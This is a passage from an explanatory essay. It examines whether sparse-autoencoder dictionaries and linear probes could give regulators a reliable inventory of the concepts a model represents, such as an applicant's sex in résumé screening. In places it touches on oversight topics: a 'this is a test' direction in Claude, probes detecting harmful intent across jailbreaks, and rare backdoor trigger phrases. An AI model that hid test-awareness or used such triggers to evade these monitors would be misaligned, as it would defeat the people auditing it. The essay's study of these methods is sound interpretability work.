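A dictionary describes one layer of the model. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, looking for one with many features that was not yet specialised in predicting the next token. In a screening model, an early layer might yield "netball" and a later one "woman". Dictionary quality also varies with depth. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activations of a small Qwen model with reconstructions and measured how much of its performance survived. Most of it survived in the first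 two layers, much less in the next few, and gradually more after that.

The developer also has to decide which part of the layer to use, and the evidence on this conflicts. McDougall and colleagues found that reconstructing the residual stream harmed the model's predictions most, while He and colleagues found that reconstructing the attention output did.

A larger dictionary leaves less of the model's activations unexplained. According to a formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results, going from 1 million to 16 million features, with 32 active at a time, would lower the unexplained share from about 36 to 30 percent. The entries also become narrower, because a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several specific ones. For example, a "sport" feature might split into features for a dozen different games.

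Some entries in a large dictionary may be empty. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35 percent in the one with 4 million, and 65 percent in the one with 34 million, which left about 12 million live features. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the dead share to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million, mainly by changing the encoder's starting values and adding a loss term that reactivates dead features. Their dictionary had more live features, about 15 million, despite being less than half the size, so a disclosure that states only the total could mislead.

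**Sparsity.** Allowing more features per token improves the reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured two of Google's dictionaries for the same layer of a small Gemma model, each with about 16,000 features. The dictionary that averaged 38 active features left 22.6 percent of the variance unexplained, and the one that averaged 76 left 18.6 percent. But allowing too many can make the list worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, on artificial data built from 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4 percent of them when it kept 20 per input, but only 23.4 percent when it kept 50. A developer can't find the right number this way for a language model, because its true features aren't known in advance.

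**Training text.** A dictionary will have few entries for subjects that rarely come up in its training text. Google's PAIR research group mapped 16,384 features of a Gemma model, and many concerned programming, probably because the training data contained a lot of code. Developers can also choose text to bring out particular features. For *Under the hood of a reasoning model*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained one dictionary for DeepSeek's R1 on a custom set of reasoning problems and another on mathematics, to bring out the features that the model uses on hard problems. The developer of a screening tool would benefit from including job applications. Larger dictionaries also need more text. Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-4, a dictionary ten times larger needed about 4.5 times as many tokens before training stopped improving it.

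Each feature's label in the inventory depends on the labelling model and the passages it is given. If the model is given only the passages that activate feature 31164353 most strongly, it will probably produce the label "the Golden Gate Bridge". If it is also given passages that activate the feature more weakly, it might produce "famous landmarks", even though the feature's direction is the same.

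Smaller decisions can go unrecorded. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the report on Alibaba's dictionaries, says that its researchers discarded extremely large activations, which occur mostly at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* points out that they did not specify the exact threshold. Someone trying to reproduce the dictionaries would have to guess it.

### Transcoders and nested dictionaries

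Two variants change what the entries describe. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input using a few active features, so its features describe a step in the computation, while an ordinary autoencoder's features describe the state at one point. This makes it easier to trace how one feature leads to another. Cross-layer transcoders do the same for many layers together. Some transcoders also add a direct linear path from input to output, so the features only have to account for the rest. Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka dictionaries, are designed to reduce absorption, in which a specific feature takes over the role of a broader one. In an ordinary dictionary, for example, "netball" may carry the information about sport, so "sport" stays inactive on a text about netball. A nested dictionary has to rebuild the activation several times, first from a small group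 of features and then from larger groups that contain it, so the early features must be broad enough to work without the later ones. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google trained its dictionaries with a version of this method because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption.

### How large the dictionaries have become

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) extracted features from a one-layer transformer. It was unclear then whether the method would work on a commercial model. By June 2024, Anthropic had reported extracting 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI 16 million from one layer of GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

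The large public releases since then cover many more layers, with smaller dictionaries for each:

| Source | Models | Layers | Features in the largest dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | One | 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | One | 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | All, with the largest dictionaries at four | 1 million |
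| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Seven Qwen models, up to 35 billion parameters | All | 128,000 |

Covering every layer takes a lot of storage and computation. To make Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, many times the number in the models it studied.

Model size is no longer much of an obstacle to collecting activations. In February 2026, Goodfire described how its engineers had gathered 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Developers also use dictionaries on their own closed models. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it experimented with sparse autoencoder features when assessing the model's alignment.

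A developer with a dictionary for every layer could claim a very long list of concepts. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with about 80,000 features each, or roughly 5 million entries. But a concept that persists through the model can appear in many of the dictionaries, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that dictionaries from neighbouring layers are highly similar. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, they got several features for more or less the same concept. They had to remove the near-duplicates layer by layer, and a developer would need to do the same before it could say how many concepts its list contained.

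## Could a developer report instead on concepts named in advance?

A regulator concerned about hiring wants to know about sex and race, and has little use for a list of 5 million features. It could publish a checklist of concepts, such as "the applicant is a woman", "the applicant is Black" and "this is a test", and require each developer to report whether its model represents them. Because all developers would answer the same questions, their disclosures would be easier to compare than their dictionaries. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.

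### How a probe works

To build a probe for sex, a developer gathers job applications from women and men, runs them through the model and records one activation for each. Researchers often use the last token, because attention can carry information there from the whole text. A linear probe turns the activation x into a probability:

score = w · x + b

probability of "woman" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

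Here w holds one weight for each number in x, w · x is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the known answers as well as possible. For example, with w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1, an activation of (2.0, 0.4) gets a score of 1.8 and a probability of 86 percent, while (0.2, 0.6) gets a score of −1 and a probability of 27 percent. The developer can also run the finished probe at every token, as *What are They Thinking?* (2026) does to track how concepts strengthen and fade as a text gets longer.

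Some items on the checklist may need even less work. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic found its direction for "this is a test" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by taking activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and subtracting those on prompts like "you are talking to a real user".

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built an early version of the checklist for image classifiers. A user supplies pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations, and the direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v. The method then measures how a small step along v changes the model's score for a class, such as "zebra":

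sensitivity = (class score at x + εv − class score at x) / ε, for a very small ε

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They rejected a concept if its scores did not differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used classifiers, they found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron" and a racial concept relevant to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the classifiers to recognise sex or race.

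TCAV measures a concept's effect on the output, not just whether the concept is present. But the TCAV score counts only whether each effect is positive, not how large it is. In hiring, a TCAV score of 0.9 would mean that a small step towards "woman" raised the model's score for "interview" in 90 percent of applications, even if the increase was never large enough to change a decision.

### When a probe succeeds

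A probe can succeed because of what it learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "netball" might always count as a preposition. No rule of language links words to these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. The gap between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

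selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorise nearly everything. Barez and colleagues write that when selectivity is this low, a researcher cannot tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant patterns. A checklist rule would therefore have to specify the type of probe, but *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree on whether to use simple probes or the most accurate ones.

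Control tasks can mislead too, because a model's activations may identify each word so clearly that a probe can look up random tags with little computation of its own. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74 percent on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Researchers can also design a control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly when copied into a run without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To measure this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same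 position. The real probes beat the controls by about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With job applications, a probe for sex might score well by detecting occupation, such as nursing. Shuffling the labels among applicants for the same job would show how well a probe could score from occupation alone.

Even when a probe detects information that is present in a model, the model may not need that information for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified tense correctly 82.8 percent of the time from one of these networks, compared with 82.9 percent for a network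 trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. In a separate comparison, starting from random vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, where guessing gives 50. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but a model that screens résumés is in a similar position, because it learned about men and women from general text before anyone used it for screening.

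More recent work also finds information that models don't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74 percent of the cases where the model had answered wrongly. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied requests for help with emails and job applications. The model encoded the gender of the name signed at the end, but that gender had no effect on the responses. Wording more common among women, such as "perhaps" and "isn't it?", did make the responses plainer and less formal. Van Koevering and Field examined the encoding in a small Llama model but ran most of the behavioural tests on GPT-4, so the evidence that a model encodes the name's gender without using it is only suggestive.

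### When a probe fails

A developer that reports "not found" may have probed the wrong layer or token, or used too few examples. The model may also represent the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that even when a model stores concepts as directions, as the superposition hypothesis supposes, there may be no linear formula that can recover them.

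Suppose, for example, that a model stores three concepts in two numbers, with "sport" along (1, 0), "music" along (0, 1) and "woman" along (1, 1). At most one concept is present at a time, and its strength varies. Anyone who knew this could identify the concept from the ratio of the two numbers. A linear probe for "woman" would need a high score at (1, 1) and low scores at (3, 0) for strong sport, (0, 3) for strong music and (0, 0) for none of the three. But (1, 1) is the average of those three points, so its score is the average of their scores and must also be low.

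A more complex probe could solve this, but it would also be better at memorising. The developer would have to show that its probe was powerful enough to find the concept, but not so powerful that it could report one the model lacked. A "not found" entry would be more credible if the developer showed that the same procedure detected an applicant's sex when the application stated it outright, and reported how subtle the cues could become before detection failed. Even then, the entry would not prove that the concept was absent. The image models that count objects, for example, used information at the objects' positions that probes could barely read.

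### What the entry for sex would need

The training data should contain pairs of applications that differ only in cues to the applicant's sex. If the women's applications came mostly from nurses and the men's from engineers, the probe could learn to detect occupation instead of sex. The developer should also test the probe on kinds of cue it wasn't trained on, for instance by training it on names and pronouns and testing it on clubs and colleges. A probe that recognised only names would miss a woman whose application mentioned netball if the employer had deleted her name.

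Removing every confound is difficult. To test for inferred race, Karvonen and Marks added alumni network memberships to résumés, using either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same regions, but acknowledged that a college can still signal prestige and academic focus. Similarly, playing netball can suggest a person's school and country as well as their sex. Including men who play netball and women who play rugby would help separate sex from these other associations.

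The entry should state two error rates for each kind of cue, because overall accuracy depends on who applies. Suppose the probe flags 90 percent of women and wrongly flags 10 percent of men. Among 1,000 applicants for an engineering job, 100 of them women, it would flag 90 women and 90 men, so half of those it identified as women would be men. The developer should also report the probe's selectivity and the results of a classifier that only counts words in the application. If that classifier did as well as the probe, the probe's success would be little evidence about the model.

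A positive entry for sex would not show that a model discriminates. Most capable language models would probably get one, since they need some concept of sex to use pronouns correctly. Karvonen and Marks found that four models showed almost no bias on simple hiring prompts. Bias appeared when they added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. A probe for sex would presumably have succeeded on both sets of prompts, so the checklist entry would have been the same for a nearly fair process and a biased one.

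Evidence of discrimination has to come from the model's decisions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compares the salaries that models give to male and female versions of matched résumés, including versions that differ only in the name. This kind of test needs no access to activations, but it cannot show which internal concept caused a gap. To find the cause, the developer would have to change the concept inside the model and measure the decisions again.

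### Are probes better than dictionaries?

For concepts named in advance, the evidence favours ordinary probes over dictionary features. A developer that had already trained a dictionary might still prefer to answer the checklist from it, by finding the features for "woman" and reporting those.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained standard probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and other probes on the dictionary features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on fresh data, first choosing among only the standard probes and then among both kinds. They picked dictionary probes for 14 tasks, but adding these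 probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also didn't consistently help when there were few examples, the classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

The result depended on how good the competing probe was. Dictionary probes won on 2.2 percent of tasks when reading only the last token. Their share rose to 19.6 percent when they used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7 percent when the standard probes could also combine information from many tokens. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5, but scored only 0.64 on French versions of the texts. A developer whose tool screens applications in several languages would have to test its probe in each one.

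In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a harder concept, whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with new jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get past a model's safeguards). They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes built on a few dictionary features did nearly as well on familiar data but worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

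Marks, the co-author of the résumé study, objected that this does not test whether a dictionary is complete. Even if a dictionary captured every concept perfectly, a probe limited to a few features might not generalise better than one that used the whole activation. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the gap still counted against dictionaries, because it meant they had not isolated a concept that mattered in practice. Marks is right about probes limited to a few features, but Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes without that limit on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. These scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar data and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts, so the dictionary had lost some relevant information.

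Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such comparisons miss the value of dictionaries for finding concepts nobody has named. They suggest using dictionaries to look for unexpected influences on hiring decisions. A developer could find the features that best predict "interview" or "reject", label them, and then check directly whether applications with the labelled properties fare differently. An unreliable feature does less harm here than in a probe, because the later check can expose it. Peng and colleagues do not test this on hiring, but they cite a study of news headlines in which a dictionary produced more statistically significant hypotheses about what engages readers than other methods.

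Smith and colleagues similarly learned from their dictionary that only the harmless prompts in an early version of their data contained questions, so a probe could have "detected" harm by responding to missing question marks. They doubted that they would have noticed this from linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a comparable flaw through dictionary features, but then showed that an ordinary probe could have led them to it. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation. Probes can therefore also reveal something unexpected, but only after somebody has chosen a concept to train them on.

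A checklist has the same limit. Suppose a screening model marked down applicants who wrote "perhaps" and "I think", which women do more often than men, but did not represent those applicants as women. The developer could truthfully report that neutralising the direction for sex did not change the model's scores, and the checklist would cover hedging only if the regulator had thought to ask about it.

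## How much would a dictionary leave out?

A dictionary could contain a feature for hedging even if no regulator had thought to ask about it. This advantage over a checklist depends on how many of the model's concepts the dictionary includes. A developer could state that share as a percentage only if it knew how many concepts the model had in total, and nobody knows that for any large language model.

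The developer chooses the number of features in a dictionary, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, so that number doesn't show how many features the model has. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total for Claude 3 Sonnet, but they thought their 34 million features were probably orders of magnitude too few. They also thought that finding the rest in every layer would take much more computation than training the model.

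The total also depends on what counts as one concept, so two honest developers could disagree about it even if they agreed on everything inside the model. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", in which any of 77 occupations could be the subject or the object. If "the chef is the subject" and "the chef is the object" are separate concepts, the occupations alone produce 154 concepts. If the model stores occupations and grammatical roles separately and combines them, 79 concepts are enough, 77 for the occupations and two for the roles. A formula that combines words and roles captured over 60 percent of the variance in the activations of three language models, so the smaller count is at least plausible.

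### What researchers measure instead

The most common substitute is the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary explains, which was at least 65 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet. But a concept can matter to a decision while adding very little variance. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 10, and a concept present in 1 percent of texts adds a vector of length 1. The concept contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 1², or about 0.01, to the variance. This is about a tenth of a percent of the total, so a dictionary that left the concept out could still explain 99.9 percent.

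A dictionary can also rebuild activations well from the wrong parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) made artificial data from features they chose, so they knew what a perfect dictionary would contain. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this artificial data, but a developer that reported only how much variance its dictionary explained could not rule out a similar gap.

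Another measure is how well the model works when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A language model's loss is low when it predicts the next token well. Researchers often compare the rise in loss with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero:

score = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the normal loss were 2, the loss with zeros 12 and the loss with the reconstruction 2.18, the score would be 98.2 percent. Gao and colleagues got this score for their dictionary of 16 million features. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much computation. The score is high because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text. A dictionary could leave out a concept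 that determines whether the model answers "interview" or "reject" without noticeably changing that average.

Developers can also check for concepts they expect to find. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language, and recorded how well the best single feature did on each. This comes closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it covers only the concepts someone thought to test. A larger dictionary is also more likely to match a concept by chance. In tests on image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that even an untrained dictionary matches known concepts better as it gets larger, and recommends subtracting the untrained score. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on real activations, using dictionaries whose directions or activation patterns were partly random. These scored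 0.69 at detecting known concepts from a few features, compared with 0.72 for fully trained dictionaries.

### Rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs in their largest dictionary. To search for a concept, they gave the model a short text ending in the concept's name and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically described the concept.

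How often a concept appears in text largely determines whether it gets a feature. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens to have the same chance, the dictionary would need about a billion live features.

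A concept without a feature of its own may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could specify by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The reconstruction can therefore be accurate even when the list of features omits a concept the model uses. A list could include "religious head covering" and "Punjab" but have no entry for "the applicant is Sikh", although the model could identify many Sikh applicants from the two together.

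Adding training text about a rare subject helps only if the developer knows that the subject is missing. Lamsiyah and colleagues tested a method that trains features to be active at chosen frequencies. On artificial data with 128 features, the method recovered all of them when the chosen frequencies covered the full range, but only five (3.9 percent) when they did not.

### What larger dictionaries still fail to explain

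Part of the gap may remain however large the dictionary gets. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results, and it includes an error that does not shrink as features are added. With 32 features active at a time, this error is about 20 percent of the variance. They suggested that the activations might contain noise or other structure that a sum of a few features cannot capture.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models failed to explain. They subtracted each reconstruction from the original activation and tried to predict the leftover with a linear function of the activation. If the leftover consisted of directions the dictionary had not yet learned, this function should predict much of it. The function accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the leftover, depending on the dictionary.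 In the middle layers, the unpredicted part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if the number of active features was held fixed. Large and small dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

Engels and colleagues found that the unpredictable part raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, just as the predictable part did, so an inventory could not dismiss it as noise that doesn't affect the model. When they trained new dictionaries on it, the features were harder to interpret. But some of it may be a fault of the method, because it shrank when they allowed more features to be active or used information from dictionaries for earlier layers.

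Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that a dictionary can miss something with an obvious effect on what a model writes. They gave Google's Gemma 3 4B prompts that asked for translations into English, and prompts that asked for the same content in other languages. They averaged each group's activations at the last token of the prompt and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction at a single layer about halfway through the model switched most of the other translations to English. They then searched the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, but no set of features reproduced this effect. An inventory based on those features would omit a signal that can determine the language of the answer.

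### Concepts absorbed into other entries

Absorption, the problem that nested dictionaries are designed to reduce, can leave a concept with an entry that misses some of the texts where the concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain why with the word "short", which starts with S. An ideal dictionary would have one feature for the word "short" and another for "starts with S", and both would activate on this word. But training rewards a dictionary for using as little total strength as possible. Suppose both concepts are present at strength 1, and their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Two separate features then need a total strength of 2, while a single feature that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a strength of 1.41.

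The dictionary therefore does better if it adds some of the "starts with S" direction to the feature for "short" and leaves the general feature inactive on that word. The general feature still activates on most other words that start with S, so its most strongly activating examples look fine. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from four features. The dictionary recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only together with another.

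They also found absorption in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S", but on the word "short" it was inactive and feature 1085, which detects that word, was active instead. Feature 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's was, but feature 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing feature 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Removing it had no significant effect if they first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction, which shows that the model was using the absorbed part to answer.

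Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was worse in dictionaries with more features or with fewer active at a time. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over.

In a screening model, the feature for "netball" could absorb the concept "woman". The inventory would still contain a convincing entry for "the applicant is a woman", but that feature would be inactive on the netball player's application. If the developer removed that feature to measure how much sex affected interview rates, the result would leave out the effect on her and on anyone else whose sex the model inferred from netball. A probe trained on many kinds of cue might reveal the problem, since none of the dictionaries Chanin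 and colleagues tested detected first letters as well as a linear probe.

### Circles, layers and attention

A list of directions can also omit how concepts relate to one another. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and gives evidence that they use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. If the days are evenly spaced, moving forward two days means turning two-sevenths of the way around the circle. A dictionary might list all seven days but omit their order, which the model needs for this calculation. A similar problem could arise if a model used in hiring represented age along a curve and the dictionary split the curve into "student", "mid-career" and "near retirement".

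*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the idea that the model represents weekdays as a circle. In ordinary sentences, activations can appear to fall between two weekdays, as if the model were moving around a ring. The paper tests whether the rest of the sentence is shifting them by putting each of the seven days into the same sentence and subtracting the average of the seven activations. If the days are separate spokes, a dictionary with seven entries would leave out much less than it would if they formed a circle.

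A dictionary will also leave out anything outside the layers the developer studied. Templeton and colleagues studied only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so some of the missing boroughs might have had features in other layers. They also suspected that models spread many features across several layers. Studying the residual stream helps capture what earlier layers added but misses what later layers add. A dictionary for the residual stream also does not show how attention moved information from one token to another. It might show that "woman" was active at the point of the verdict without showing that the information came from "netball".

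### Do larger dictionaries fill the gaps?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features, which they call atoms, drawn from a fixed set. They prove that, if texts combine the atoms in enough different ways, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. If their assumption holds, a dictionary's completeness could be defined as the share of the atoms it includes, although nobody would yet know how many atoms there are.

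According to their main result, the recovery principle, a dictionary too small to hold every atom recovers the most common ones, and a larger dictionary keeps these and adds rarer ones. They illustrate this with someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. Having one word for both could save space in a small vocabulary, but the person would then need a second word, meaning "without the sidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are therefore better.

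For a dictionary of m features, the principle guarantees that an atom is included if:

share of texts containing the atom ≥ C × sum of the shares for all atoms ranked below the m-th most common

Here C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for concepts that occur only together with a broader one, such as "short", which occurs only with "starts with S".

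They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. For each model, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. About 70 percent of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary. For dictionaries with 32,768 features, 49 percent did on one model and 39 percent on the other. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions, the overlap was at most 15 percent.

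The theory also predicts that broad concepts lost through absorption should return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues checked this with words that start with "a". For three dictionaries, the table gives the percentage of words on which the best feature for "starts with a" was active:

| Features in the dictionary | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
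| 512 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

The smallest dictionary had one feature for the whole family. The middle one had features for the separate two-letter beginnings, each with some of the direction for "a" mixed in, so the general feature was often inactive. The largest had room for both levels. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed smaller dictionaries to use more features at once. This suggests that absorption may come from allowing too few active features, and that the increase in absorption with dictionary size that Chanin and colleagues saw may eventually reverse. But Chanin and colleagues studied the residual streams of language models, where the recovery principle has not yet been shown to hold.

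Peng and colleagues also argue that circles and curves are compatible with their theory, because ordinary features that tend to occur together can produce such shapes. They show that small sets of features can recover the shapes for dates and colours. The constant error that Engels and colleagues found is harder to reconcile with the theory, which assumes that atoms account for the whole activation.

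Even if the assumption is correct, the guarantee is weak. Suppose 10 million atoms don't fit in the dictionary, and each appears in one text in 100 million. Their shares add up to 0.1, so if C were 1, the principle would guarantee a place only to atoms that appear in at least a tenth of all texts. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the principle guarantees. The guarantee also requires the developer to set the number of active features correctly, although the simulations suggest some room for error.

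A guarantee that favours common concepts is most useful to a regulator concerned with common concepts. A concept of sex would probably be common enough, because so much text is about men and women. Membership of a small religion might not be, and a secret phrase that made a model misbehave would be rare by design.

Training on job applications would probably help with disability, pregnancy and religion, which are likely to come up more often there than on the web, but it might not help with a characteristic that only one applicant in 10,000 mentions. To detect a characteristic that rare, the developer would do better to write test applications that mention it and train a probe.

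## Would two competent teams produce the same list?

An incomplete list could still be a workable disclosure if every team that followed the method left out the same concepts. That depends on identifiability, meaning that the data and the method fix a single answer. The equation x + y = 10 does not identify x, because x could be 4 or 7. Adding x − y = 2 fixes x at 6.

Dictionary learning can leave the choice of directions open in the same way. Suppose a text has the activation (3, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds it with strengths of 3 and 1. A dictionary with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) rebuilds it with strengths of 2.83 and 1.41. Both use two features, so this text gives no reason to prefer either. A text with the activation (3, 0) favors the first dictionary, which needs only one feature for it, while the second needs two. The choice of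 dictionary therefore depends partly on how often concepts appear separately in the training text.

Nelson and colleagues call a sparse autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would produce features with nearly the same directions, and nearly the same strengths on every text, ignoring the features' order and sign. Researchers can test for this by training twice and comparing the results, without knowing the model's true concepts.

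A regulator would struggle to enforce a disclosure that failed this test. Suppose a developer's inventory had no entry for "the applicant is pregnant", and the regulator's own team trained a dictionary on the same model and found one. The developer could blame the random seed, the number that determines an autoencoder's starting values. The regulator could hardly fine a company for an omission that an honest one might have made by chance. It could still test any direction the developer had published, so instability mainly weakens the inference that the model doesn't use a concept missing from the list.

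### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. Because features have no natural order, they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with one in the other, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

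Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 45 degrees). By this standard, the dictionaries shared 42 percent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30 percent.

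Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight. Some unmatched features were interpretable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in a second run responded to characters inside longer words.

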